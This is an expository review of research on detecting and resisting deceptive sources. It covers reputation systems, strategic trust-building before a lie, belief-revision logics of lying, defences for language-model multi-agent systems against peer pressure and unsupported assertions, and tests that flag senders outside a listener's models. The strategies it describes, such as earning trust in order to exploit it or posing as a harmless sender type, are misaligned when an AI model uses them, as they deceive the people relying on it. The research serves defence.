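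Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 sellers and 20 advisers. The lying advisers inverted their opinions, describing a seller that was 90% reliable as 10% reliable. The researchers compared TRAVOS with an extension of the beta system that assumes most advisers are honest and ignores opinions far from the average. In markets with liars, TRAVOS was always at least as accurate as the extension. It also improved with experience of each adviser, while the extension did not.

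When half the advisers lied, both systems still did better than a listener that rated every seller at 0.5. When all of them lied, both did worse than that listener, though TRAVOS was misled less. TRAVOS can learn to ignore an adviser but not to reverse its advice, so it can't use the information in a liar's inverted reports. Learning also took time. With half the advisers lying and only ten past dealings per adviser, agents that combined advice with their own experience did worse for a while than agents that ignored advice. This disadvantage disappeared with 20 dealings per adviser.

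These results show that a listener can learn how much to discount a liar without modelling its mind, at least if the liar does not change its habits. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS assumes stable behaviour and that this assumption is often unsafe.

### Building trust in order to spend it

A patient deceiver can choose when to lie. Suppose it makes 18 true reports, which give it a reliability of 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95, and then lies once on a high-stakes question. When the listener discovers the lie, the sender's reliability falls only to 19 ÷ 21, or 0.90, and another 19 true reports bring it back to 0.95. The sender can therefore lie occasionally and still keep an excellent record, and the listener may lose more from each lie than it gained from all the true reports before it.

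Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case of this kind. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The sale collapsed only because the buyer became suspicious just before paying.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, such as consistently giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend until it can gain more by exploiting the trust it has earned.

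Suppose a sender earns one unit each time the listener believes a true report, and values each round's earnings at 90% of the previous round's. If the relationship continues indefinitely, honesty is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10 units. If a lie ends the relationship, the sender does better by lying once a single lie would earn it more than 10 units. With only three rounds left, honesty is worth 2.71 units, so a much smaller gain is enough to make lying the better choice.

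In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) work through a related example, based on a model by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills a post in each of five periods. A safe candidate always gives the board 0.5 points. A more able candidate gives it 1 point if he follows the policy it wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the able candidate shares its aims. If he doesn't, he prefers the opposite policy, but he also values being appointed.

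In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg describe, the board appoints the able candidate in each of the first four periods. For the first three, he follows the board's policy whatever his aims are, so the board learns nothing from his good conduct and still puts the probability that he shares its aims at 0.33. In the fourth period, a candidate with opposed aims defects half the time, so if the board sees good conduct, it raises that probability to 0.50. In the last period, an opposed candidate always defects if he has the post.

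The beta rule would treat the first three periods as evidence of reliability. The board does not, because it knows that an opponent would have behaved just as well. But the board still benefits from the opponent's patience. Even if the candidate has opposed aims, the board can expect about 3.9 points over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from always appointing the safe candidate. A record can therefore be useful to a listener even when it does not reveal the sender's motives, because a sender who wants to protect it will stay honest for a time.

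A deceiver can sometimes keep its reputation after a lie. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders with imperfect information, such as company insiders who make announcements about an asset. Because honest insiders are sometimes wrong too, a dishonest one can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain of the deception.

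Suppose honest sources make false reports 10% of the time and manipulators do so 30% of the time. If the listener starts with even odds, one false report raises the probability that the source is a manipulator to 0.75. Four true reports then lower it to 0.52. If honest sources never made mistakes, a single false report would prove that the source was a manipulator.

A deceiver can even build a reputation for ignorance. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a known adversary who may have a secret source of intelligence. If she has one, she at first does nothing with what she learns, so her target comes to think she knows nothing and acts more openly. Eventually the temptation to use the intelligence becomes too strong, and using it reveals that she has it.

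### Protecting the record

Jøsang and Ismail's system includes two adjustments that make this kind of exploitation harder. The first weights each report by how much depended on it. If the patient deceiver's 18 true reports were about trivial matters and each counts as a tenth of a report, its reliability before the important question is 0.74 instead of 0.95. The deceiver can still earn trust, but it has to tell the truth on matters where it would have gained by lying.

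The other adjustment is for the listener to gradually forget old reports, by multiplying its old counts by a fixed factor whenever a new report arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the 18 true reports give a reliability of 0.90, and the lie lowers it to 0.81. Forgetting helps the listener notice a change in behaviour sooner, but it also gradually erases the evidence of past lies. After ten more true reports, the lie counts as only about a third of a report.

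A listener can also trust a new source with little at first and raise the stakes gradually. This limits the harm an impatient deceiver can do, because it will cheat early, but a patient one will wait until the stakes are higher.

Sobel's account suggests that a listener can also protect itself by paying attention to incentives. It can be most careful when the stakes suddenly rise or the relationship is about to end, since a good record offers the least protection then. The listener needs to know something about what the sender wants, but doesn't need to simulate what the sender believes about the listener's beliefs. Whether people weigh incentives this way is a question for experiments.

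Suspicion of interested sources can also do harm, however. Morris (1997) showed that a well-meaning adviser, whom Sobel, Benabou and Laroque had assumed to be truthful, may lie to protect her reputation. He gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest recommendation on one issue matches that of many racists. If she gives it, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and pay less attention to her later advice, even if the recommendation turns out to be right. She may therefore give a false recommendation so that the policymaker will listen to her on other issues.

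In Morris's model, if the current decision is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the well-meaning adviser tells the truth. If it is unimportant enough, she conveys no information in any equilibrium. Starting with minor decisions can therefore backfire, because an honest source has the strongest reason to protect its reputation when little depends on its current report.

### Judging a source by what it says

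A listener often can't find out which of a source's reports were true, so it can't count the true and false ones. Someone who reads a distant acquaintance's claim that vaccines cause autism cannot run a trial to check it, but she can compare it with what she already believes. If the claim seems very unlikely, she can trust the acquaintance less while also believing the claim slightly more than before. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, studied how people's views of a source and its message influence each other.

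The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann express the idea in a simple Bayesian model. In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or guesses at random, and the listener updates its belief about the claim and its trust in the source together. Experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch support the model as a description of how people revise their trust in a source that reports something unlikely.

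Suppose a listener is 80% sure that the answer to a question is A, and thinks a source is equally likely to be truthful or guessing. The source says "not A".

| Answer | Source | Before the report | Chance of hearing "not A" | After hearing "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | truthful | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A | guessing | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| not A | truthful | 0.10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| not A | guessing | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

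The listener's belief in A falls from 0.80 to 0.57, and its trust in the source falls from 0.50 to 0.29. This is reasonable if the listener is right about 80% of the things it is 80% sure of, because a source that contradicts it is then more likely to be guessing. But if the answer is not A, the listener has penalised a source that may well have told the truth.

The error can build up over several questions. Suppose the listener is 80% sure of each of its answers to three separate questions and is wrong about all of them. A truthful source contradicts it each time, and the listener's trust in that source falls to 0.29, then 0.14, then 0.06. Another source repeats the listener's mistakes, and the listener's trust in that source rises to 0.62, then 0.72, then 0.80. Trusting the source that shares its errors makes it harder for the listener to learn the truth from anyone else.

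Henderson and Gebharter showed in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that two listeners who initially agree on a question can also come to disagree just because they started with different views of a source's reliability. In the box example, a report of "A" makes a listener that trusts the sender favour box A more, while one that suspects the sender is an inverting liar favours box B more.

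A listener's trust also depends on which probabilities it stores. Suppose the source in the table investigates the same question again, or makes a new guess, and again says "not A". A listener that has kept all four rows raises its trust from 0.29 to 0.44, because a guesser is less likely than a truthful source to give the same answer twice. A listener that has kept only the two totals, 0.57 for A and 0.29 for the source, lowers its trust to 0.26, because the totals don't record that the source can be truthful only if the answer is not A. Keeping every combination gives the correct result but quickly becomes impractical, so simulations with many agents usually keep only the totals.

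Bovens and Hartmann's basic model cannot represent a liar who reports the opposite of the truth. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model can, since it allows any reliability from 0 to 1, but in simulations its listeners seldom identified one. They began undecided about a claim, expected the source to be right about two times in three, and heard ten reports. When the source consistently lied, its reports agreed with one another, and the listeners took this as a sign of reliability. Overall, they were hardly more accurate than listeners whose trust never changed. Starting with trust at exactly 0.5 would not have helped, because a listener that thinks a source is right half the time learns nothing from it.

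Olsson's listeners estimated the source's reliability better when they were told how often claims of that kind were true, but their beliefs about the claim improved much less. When nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, the listeners relied so heavily on this knowledge that they almost ignored the reports.

Independent checks are a better remedy. If the listener in the table finds out that the answer was not A, only the bottom two rows remain, and its trust in the source rises to 0.67. A listener should also be careful about mixing checked and unchecked reports when it judges a source. Suppose the listener that was wrong about three questions can check one of them. Its trust in the truthful source ends at 0.67 if it judges the source on that answer alone, but at 0.24 if it also counts the two answers it could not check.

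A deceptive source that knows which reports the listener can check will lie only in the others, so checks work best when the source cannot predict them.

### Separating knowledge from intent

A single reliability score does not distinguish a misinformed source from an insincere one, a distinction the guest in Gmytrasiewicz's hotel example needed to make. In 2012 the psychologist Patrick Shafto and colleagues published a Bayesian model of how children decide whom to trust. The model treats the source's knowledge and intent as separate unknowns.

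The distinction between a source's record and its interests matters most when those interests change. Suppose a listener in the box game gives equal odds to three kinds of source: one that knows where the prize is and helps, one that knows and misleads, and one that guesses. The helper is right 90% of the time, the misleader 10% and the guesser 50%. After three false reports, the source is misleading with probability 0.85 and guessing with probability 0.15. The probability that the source's next report is true is 0.16, close to the 0.20 that the beta rule gives.

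Now suppose the source will share the prize if the listener finds it, so a source that knows the answer has a reason to reveal it. A listener that tracked the source's knowledge and intent separately gives the next report a 0.84 probability of being true, while a listener using the beta rule still gives it 0.20.

### Agents that lie about one another

A source's reputation is harder to judge when the only evidence about it comes from others who are trying to improve their own reputations. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, studied groups of agents that talk only about how honest they and the other members are. Each agent has a fixed probability of speaking honestly and tries to gain the best reputation it can. It represents its beliefs about each member's honesty, including its own, with a beta distribution.

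The agents have little firm evidence of whether a message is honest. They know when they themselves are lying, and most agents "blush" in 10% of their lies, which reveals the lie. Otherwise, a listener judges a message largely by the speaker's reputation and by how closely the message matches its own beliefs. Liars exploit this by telling the listener a slightly altered version of what it already thinks. They use these lies to promote agents that praise them and discredit agents that criticize them.

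In a simulation by Enßlin and colleagues, agents have limited memories, so they compress what they hear and lose some of the information. This loss led to echo chambers, self-deception and frozen group opinions. The researchers also compared the effects of strategies such as flattery, constant lying and aggression. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept and warn that some of its effects may come from their modelling choices. Besides records, the agents use rough guesses about what others believe and intend, both to design lies and to detect them.

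## The case for changing the rules of belief revision

Knowing that a source is unreliable helps a listener only if the listener's method of revising beliefs can use that knowledge. A listener that uses Bayes' rule can adjust the likelihoods to account for the source's unreliability. But an agent may instead hold its beliefs as sentences that it either accepts or doesn't. The best-known theory of how such an agent should revise its beliefs requires it to accept whatever it hears, even from a source it has already caught lying ten times.

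Some logicians therefore want to change the rule agents use to revise their beliefs, because it can be possible to prove that a rule protects them. An agent that never changes its mind on an unsupported assertion is protected against every sender who offers only such assertions, including kinds of liar that nobody has thought of. It doesn't need to work out the liar's motives or wait for the liar to build up a bad record.

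### The success postulate

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory of belief revision known by their initials, AGM, in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. It lists conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable method of revising this set should meet.

*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) gives the eight basic postulates, three of which matter most here. Success requires the agent to believe the new sentence after the revision. Consistency requires the revised beliefs not to contradict one another, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. Vacuity requires that if the new sentence is compatible with what the agent already believes, the agent simply adds it and whatever follows from it.

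Equivalently, an AGM agent can be pictured as ranking all possible worlds by plausibility and believing whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When it hears a new sentence, it sets aside the worlds where the sentence is false and bases its beliefs on the most plausible of the rest.

Suppose a listener has looked into the boxes and seen the prize in B, and the fixed liar then says "A". Success requires the listener to believe that the prize is in A, and consistency requires it to stop believing that the prize is in B. If someone else then says "B", the listener has to switch back. It always believes the last speaker because the rule ignores who is speaking.

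Giving up the success postulate would still leave vacuity, which makes the agent accept any report that doesn't contradict its beliefs. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, see no reason to accept information from an untrusted source just because it is compatible with what one already thinks.

A defender of AGM can reply that the theory is about information the agent has already decided to accept. The success postulate is then harmless, but the agent needs a separate procedure for deciding what to accept, and a liar tries to influence that decision.

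### Accepting part of a report

Logicians have proposed two main ways of making that decision. In credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues studied in 2001, the agent leaves its beliefs alone if a report isn't credible enough. In selective revision, which Eduardo Fermé and Hansson introduced in 1999, the agent can accept part of a report. It first passes the report through a filter, f, and then applies an ordinary AGM revision to the result:

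beliefs after the report = beliefs before, revised by f(report)

Booth and Hunter's trust-sensitive revision is a kind of selective revision in which the filter depends on what the source is competent to judge. In their example, a patient who has trouble breathing visits a doctor while wearing a jewelled necklace. The doctor says the patient has a throat infection and adds that the jewel is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel.

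There are four possible worlds, since the patient is either sick or well and the diamond is either real or fake. At first the patient thinks he is well and the diamond is real. He finds "sick, real" and "well, fake" less plausible, and "sick, fake" the least plausible. He trusts the doctor to tell sick from well but not real from fake, so he groups the two "sick" worlds together and the two "well" worlds together. Whenever the doctor's report fits one world in a group, the patient treats it as fitting the whole group. He then believes the most plausible world that remains.

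| Doctor's report | Worlds where it is true | Worlds left after the filter | What the patient then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are sick" | sick, real; sick, fake | sick, real; sick, fake | sick, real |
| "The diamond is fake" | sick, fake; well, fake | all four | well, real |
| "You are sick and the diamond is fake" | sick, fake | sick, real; sick, fake | sick, real |

Without the filter, the third report would have convinced the patient that the diamond was fake. If a jeweller had said the same thing, the patient would have grouped the possible worlds by whether the diamond was real instead, and concluded that it was fake and that he was well.

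Booth and Hunter proved that a revision method satisfies nine specific postulates if and only if it combines an AGM method with groupings of this kind. The success postulate isn't one of the nine.

*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, also covers sources that contradict each other. Suppose a general practitioner says that a patient has skin cancer and a specialist says that he doesn't. The patient gives each doctor a number for how much he trusts that doctor to tell any two worlds apart. For skin cancer, he assigns 1 to the general practitioner and 2 to the specialist. He then raises the level of trust he requires until the reports no longer conflict. Once he requires more than 1, he ignores the general practitioner on skin cancer and believes the specialist. *Joint Trust for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Booth) extends the approach to information that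 a set of agents reports together.

Hunter does not try to explain how an agent learns whom to trust. The groupings and numbers have to come from somewhere else, such as a record of each source's past reports.

### Expertise and honesty

Trusting a source's expertise differs from trusting its honesty. A patient may have reason to believe a doctor about throats even if the doctor knows nothing about jewels. But if the patient suspects that the doctor is lying, Hunter writes, the patient has little reason to believe any part of the message. Neither version of the theory covers deception, which remains future work.

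The groupings are poorly suited to liars because they treat a statement and its denial alike. If the filter leaves a source's statement unchanged, it must also leave the denial unchanged. That makes sense for expertise, since someone who can recognise a diamond can also recognise a fake. But a listener facing a sender that may be the fixed liar should doubt "A" and believe "B". With only two worlds, the listener can either group them together and ignore both reports or keep them apart and believe both.

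Selective revision in general allows a filter that ignores "A" and accepts "B". Booth and Hunter use one in a proof, as an example of a filter that no grouping of worlds can produce. An inverting liar is harder to deal with because Booth and Hunter's filters can only weaken a report. The listener can ignore what this liar says but cannot learn from it by believing the opposite.

A dishonest source can also exploit the filter. Booth and Hunter imagine a lamp that takes two batteries and is bright if both work, dim if one does and dark if neither does. You supplied one battery, which you believe works, and an adversary supplied the other. The adversary tests the lamp in private and tells you that their battery works. You trust them to recognise how bright the lamp is but not to work out which battery is good, so you shouldn't believe them, because they may have seen a dim light and assumed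 that theirs was the working battery. But if they say that both batteries work, you will believe them, because that means the lamp was bright.

An adversary who wants you to believe their claim about the battery therefore does better by claiming more. Booth and Hunter prove that trust-sensitive revision is generally open to this manipulation, except when the listener trusts the source about everything or about nothing. They find this neither surprising nor undesirable, because trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. Their reasoning holds if the adversary is honest about the brightness of the lamp, but the theory cannot represent doubt about whether they are.

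### Representing a lie

AGM describes one agent's beliefs about the world, but a lie also changes what agents believe about one another. Dynamic epistemic logic represents these beliefs with a model of possible worlds, with arrows from each world to the worlds that each agent considers possible there. Events such as announcements turn one model into another. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) treats a lie as such an event. The lie may concern a fact, another agent's beliefs, or even what somebody will come to believe because of another lie.

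van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, call a lie successful if the listener then believes it. To represent a successful lie, logicians describe two possible events, a truthful announcement and a lying one that sounds the same. The speaker knows which event is taking place, while the listener takes it for the truthful one.

Suppose the prize is in A and the sender, who knows this, says "B". The listener discards every world in which the sender could not have said "B" truthfully. It ends up falsely believing that the prize is in B and that the sender believes this too.

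The effect of a lie also depends on how the listener handles contradictions. *Dynamics of lying* (van Ditmarsch, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of listener. A credulous listener believes everything it hears, even if its beliefs become inconsistent. A sceptical listener believes a report only if it is consistent with its current beliefs. A revising listener believes every report and gives up any earlier beliefs that conflict with it, as in AGM revision. The table shows how each responds to the lie "B".

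| Listener | If it had no opinion | If it already believed "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | believes "B" | has inconsistent beliefs |
| Sceptical | believes "B" | keeps believing "A" |
| Revising | believes "B" | switches to "B" |

Scepticism in this sense depends on what the listener already believes, not on who is speaking, so it isn't discounting. All three listeners believe the lie if they have no prior opinion. If the sceptical listener hears the lie first and the truth second, it rejects the truth. The revising listener accepts the correction, but it gives up a true belief just as readily if the lie comes second.

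Van Ditmarsch gives each of these logics a complete set of axioms, from which one can derive every statement that is valid in the logic. This guarantees that one can correctly derive the consequences of a lie for each kind of listener, but it doesn't show that any of the three kinds responds sensibly.

The revising listener also raises an open problem in logic. According to Thielscher and Son, there is no established theory of how to update a single model of several agents' beliefs when one of those beliefs turns out to be false. They extend the AGM postulates to this setting and give a simple method that meets them all, but they have difficulty with the further postulates for repeated revision.

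### Lies that a listener cannot follow

These logics of lying assume that everyone reasons perfectly and to any depth. The 2026 logic by Top and colleagues removes this assumption by attaching a level to each belief. An agent reasoning at a given level can attribute only lower levels to others, and at level 0 it can't represent anyone else's beliefs.

In their main example of a lie, the speaker knows that something is true and says "I don't believe it". In the box game, a sender that had seen the prize in A would say "I don't believe that it's in A". A listener that understood this statement and knew that the sender had looked would conclude that the prize was in B. The level 0 listener also assumes that the speaker is truthful, but it can't interpret a statement about the speaker's beliefs, so it learns nothing about where the prize is and the lie fails.

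The same limitation keeps this listener from learning anything from a truthful statement about someone's beliefs. Its protection also depends on the choice to model it as ignoring statements it can't follow. Top and colleagues also describe listeners that ignore only the part of a statement they can't follow, which fits evidence that children who fail to reason at level 2 tend to fall back on level 1. Such a listener might hear "I don't believe that it's in A" as "it isn't in A" and be deceived.

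Top and colleagues prove that their axioms are sound and complete, and that no event can remove the limits on an agent's levels. They have not yet tested the logic against human behaviour, but they propose experiments on how adults handle statements beyond their level.

### Reaching the truth despite errors

A listener that accepts a false report may still reach the truth if later reports correct the error. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) worked out which revision methods reliably do this. Their agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility and receives an endless stream of observations. It succeeds if it settles permanently on the true world after a finite number of observations. A method is universal if, with a suitable initial ranking, it succeeds on every problem that any method could solve.

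Conditioning, lexicographic revision and minimal revision are three methods of revising beliefs after a new observation. Conditioning deletes every world that conflicts with the observation. Lexicographic revision keeps every world but moves those that fit the observation above those that don't, and otherwise preserves their order. Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the fitting worlds to the top and leaves the rest in their original order. All three obey the success postulate, at least when some world fits the observation.

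If every observation is true and every observable truth is eventually observed, conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, but minimal revision is not. Suppose an agent knows that at least one of two batteries works, and each of its observations is either "the first works" or "the second works". It considers it most plausible that only the first works, next that only the second does, and least plausible that both do. Both actually work. Under minimal revision, the agent concludes that only the first works when it observes "the first works", and that only the second works when it observes "the second works", so it can alternate between these two false beliefs forever. Under either of the other methods, it correctly concludes that both work once it has made both observations.

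For some problems, conditioning and lexicographic revision need an unusual initial ranking in which every world is less plausible than some other. When the agent can observe that something is false as well as that something is true, an ordinary ranking is enough.

The results change if some observations are wrong. Baltag and colleagues call a stream fair if it eventually includes every observable truth, contains only finitely many errors and later corrects each error by presenting its opposite. Conditioning can fail on a fair stream because conditioning on a single error deletes the true world, and later observations can't restore it. Lexicographic revision remains universal on fair streams, while minimal revision fails even without errors.

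The proof uses a property of lexicographic revision. If the agent hears something false, then any number of other reports, and then the correction, its ranking ends up exactly as it would have been without the false report. A listener can therefore believe everything it hears and still reach the truth, which suggests that the success postulate isn't always the problem. Conditioning fails because the agent permanently discards worlds based on one report.

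However, the stream is only assumed to be fair, and a liar has no reason to keep it fair. Suppose an honest sender keeps saying "B" and the fixed liar keeps saying "A". The errors never end, and a lexicographic listener believes whoever spoke last. An adversary who controls what the listener hears can also withhold corrections. Even if the stream is fair in the long run, the theorem doesn't limit how long a correction can take, so a deceiver can wait to correct a lie until the listener has acted on it.

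Baltag and colleagues study errors of observation and do not consider adversaries. The listener might be left with a fair stream if it could filter out the liar's reports, but it would first need a way to identify them.

### Rules for language-model agents

Two proposals from 2026 restrict belief revision in systems where several language models exchange messages. Models in these systems sometimes change their answers because other models disagree with them, even though they have seen no new evidence.

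*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) gives a program called a router control over each agent's official beliefs, which are probabilities over a fixed list of possible answers. A contract, written in advance, specifies which kinds of evidence permit which changes. Evidence must be a token, a record that the router can check, such as the output of a software tool or a signed quotation from an approved source. If a message contains no valid token, the router applies a fallback rule, which can lower the agent's confidence but cannot change its leading answer.

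Alqithami proves that under such a contract, messages without valid tokens cannot change an agent's leading answer, and that with a suitable fallback rule they cannot raise its confidence either. Every change of leading answer also leaves a certificate that an auditor can inspect. The proofs assume that the router applies the contract faithfully. Changing the rules is attractive because guarantees like these hold no matter how many agents repeat a claim or how persuasive those agents are.

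The guarantee covers unsupported assertions but not misleading evidence. A signature shows where a token came from, not whether the system has interpreted it correctly. In Alqithami's simulations, the contracts were vulnerable to errors that affected many tokens at once. A sender can also mislead by selecting which genuine evidence to send. The router controls only the official beliefs, not the model's private reasoning.

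In an experiment on 3,000 rows of KAIROS, a benchmark for peer pressure among language models, agents kept their answers when messages carried no tokens. This shows that the router did what the proofs require, but it preserves wrong answers as well as right ones.

In a separate test on 200 scientific claims, evidence could change the answers. Accuracy was 53.0% with contracts and 49.0% for a baseline called RAW. The contracts improved 20 answers and worsened 12. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if helpful and harmful changes were equally likely. A third system, "clean RAG", reached 61.5%. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant passages before it answers.

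Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a broader design. Their system would keep an explicit record of each agent's beliefs and the evidence for them. A component called a "Cognitive Firewall" would limit or reject a belief change that had little evidence behind it but strongly exploited the agent's vulnerabilities. The system would also check whether sources that agreed were independent of each other. In one of their examples, a seller controls a group of bidders who fake strong demand, so a buyer concludes that the item must be valuable.

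Li and colleagues propose an architecture but do not prove that it would work. They list practical obstacles, including false positives, the difficulty of tying beliefs to evidence and the risk that someone could misuse the system.

Another of their examples comes from Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find and vote out the wolves hidden among them. One wolf accuses its partner, the villagers vote the partner out, and they conclude that the accuser must be on their side. The accusation is true and the villagers can check it, so a rule that demands evidence would accept it. Their mistake is to trust the accuser as well, and to avoid it they would need to ask what a wolf could gain by telling the truth.

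## The case for noticing that one's model has failed

Villagers in Werewolf can ask what a wolf could gain by telling the truth, but this protects them only against plans they can think of, and a clever wolf may have one they can't. A listener can still notice that events are not going as it expected, stop relying on its explanations, and protect itself, even if it never finds out what the sender was doing.

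Alon and colleagues develop this idea in the 2026 journal version of *ℵ-IPOMDP*, where the Hebrew letter aleph stands for senders outside the listener's models.

### Senders that a listener cannot represent

A level k listener has no model of senders at level k or above, while a sender at level k+1 has a complete model of the listener. To model that sender, the listener would have to model the sender's model of the listener, which would include the listener's model of the sender, and so on without end.

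Faster computers would not solve this. If a listener had a procedure that correctly predicted any sender's next report, a sender that could run the same procedure could work out the prediction and report something else. Reasoning one level deeper helps against a particular sender, but a sender that reasons one level deeper still can mislead the listener again. In the fruit game, the level 3 buyer gained little from its extra depth, but that may not hold in other games.

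The limit applies to hierarchies with finitely many levels, where the best reply to a strategy can lie outside the set of strategies the listener considers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set without this gap. It contains every strategy a computer could carry out, and the best strategies for players unsure which member of the set they face. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it. An ordinary computer can approximate the resulting strategies ever more closely, but cannot calculate how close it has come. The result shows that mutual modelling without a top level is logically possible, but does not give a listener a usable defence.

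A listener using Bayes' rule gets no warning when it meets a type of sender it failed to consider. The probabilities of the types on its list always add up to 1, so if one type becomes less likely, another must become more likely. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) and *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) both point out that these probabilities rank the types against one another and do not show that any of them is correct.

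Suppose a listener in the box game thinks the sender is equally likely to be honest or a guesser, and the sender's first ten reports all turn out to be false. Bayes' rule makes the listener practically certain that the sender is a guesser, even though a guesser would be wrong ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The listener could notice this by checking how well its most probable explanation fits the reports, but updating its beliefs does not include that check.

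### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues define deception by four axioms. The deceptive plan must be worth at least as much to the deceiver as any alternative, including honesty. The victim must, for some period, find a false account of the deceiver at least as probable as the true one. This false belief must lead the victim to act in a way that benefits the deceiver and harms the victim. The deceiver must also reason at a higher level than the victim, so that the victim remains unaware of the deception.

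The fourth condition excludes much ordinary lying. The fixed liar in the box example would not count as a deceiver, because it has no theory of mind. Two people who reason equally deeply could never deceive each other under this definition. The definition suits an argument about the limits of modelling better than everyday usage.

The third condition gives the victim something to measure. Its true loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by seeing through the deception. It cannot calculate that, but it can calculate a substitute:

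estimated regret = reward received − reward expected

The expected reward comes from the victim's own beliefs, which may be false. If the result is negative round after round, something is probably wrong with those beliefs, even if the victim has no better ones.

### Posing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues test their proposal mainly in the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. Each offer also acts as a report, because the receiver uses it to infer what kind of sender made it.

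The level 0 receiver considers three kinds of sender, all at level −1. One makes random offers. The other two are threshold senders, which aim to keep more than a minimum share, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. A threshold sender opens with an offer close to zero. It raises the offer after a refusal, and after an acceptance it never offers more than the receiver has just accepted. The receiver should therefore refuse a threshold sender's low offers until the sender will go no higher. It should accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't affect the next offer.

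The level 1 sender also has a minimum share, but it can simulate the receiver and plan around its reactions. It opens with a fairly high offer. A threshold sender would be very unlikely to do this, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

The low offers do not make a random sender any less likely. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, so twelve zeros in a row are as likely as any other sequence of 12 offers, about one in three trillion. In the simulations, the receiver considered a random sender the most probable explanation throughout the game. On average, the deceiver kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its minimum share was 0.1, and 70% more if it was 0.5.

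The deceiver can gain by posing as any type of sender that the receiver would treat more favourably than it would treat the deceiver, not only as a random sender.

### Two tests of the receiver's models

The deceiver's offers are less varied than a typical random sender's, and they add up to less. Alon and colleagues give the receiver a test for each difference. After every round, the receiver applies both tests to every type of sender on its list.

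The first test asks whether the sender's behaviour is typical of the type. If a type's actions don't depend on earlier rounds, the receiver can compare how often each action has occurred with how often the type should produce it. The behaviour passes if each difference is at most a fraction δ of the expected frequency. Frequencies vary widely in short games, so δ has to change as the game goes on.

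A threshold sender's offers do depend on earlier rounds, so for cases like this the researchers use a version based on gzip, a common file-compression program:

1. The receiver simulates the type 200 times, adding one offer to each simulated sequence in every round.
2. It compresses each simulated sequence and records how much it shrinks.
3. It compresses the real sequence of offers in the same way.
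4. The real sequence passes if its result lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated results.

A repetitive sequence compresses more than a varied one, so a sender that keeps offering 0.1 will have trouble passing as random. A higher δ makes the test stricter. The result has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles when δ is 0.1, and between the 30th and 70th when δ is 0.3.

The second test compares the receiver's total earnings with the totals it would expect from each type. The receiver again simulates 200 games, using its own strategy and the type's, and checks whether its real total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. For example, if the receiver accepts every offer, a random sender would give it 1.5 units on average over three rounds, and 0.7 or less only 9% of the time. With ω at 0.1, a sender that offered 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 would therefore fail the test in the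 third round.

A type stays on the list only if it has passed both tests in every round so far. The receiver never restores an excluded type, because it assumes that senders don't change type during a game. While any type remains, the receiver keeps acting on its Bayesian beliefs. If none remains, it concludes that none of its models fits the sender and switches to a strategy that ignores those beliefs.

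### What the receiver does after an alarm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the new strategy is minimax. The player chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, so it doesn't need to know anything about its opponent.

Alon and colleagues illustrate this with a game between a row player and a column player. Only the row player may know which of two payoff tables applies. In one table, the top row earns the row player 4, 0 or 2, depending on the column, and the bottom row earns it 4, 0 or −2. A level 1 row player can bluff by choosing the bottom row, as though the other table applied, but a level 2 column player sees through the bluff and makes the row player lose 2. The row player cannot model this opponent, and neither player learns its earnings until the end, so the row player has to rely on the typicality test. When that test fails, it moves to the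 top row, where the worst outcome is 0. The column player's best reply then leaves both players with 0.

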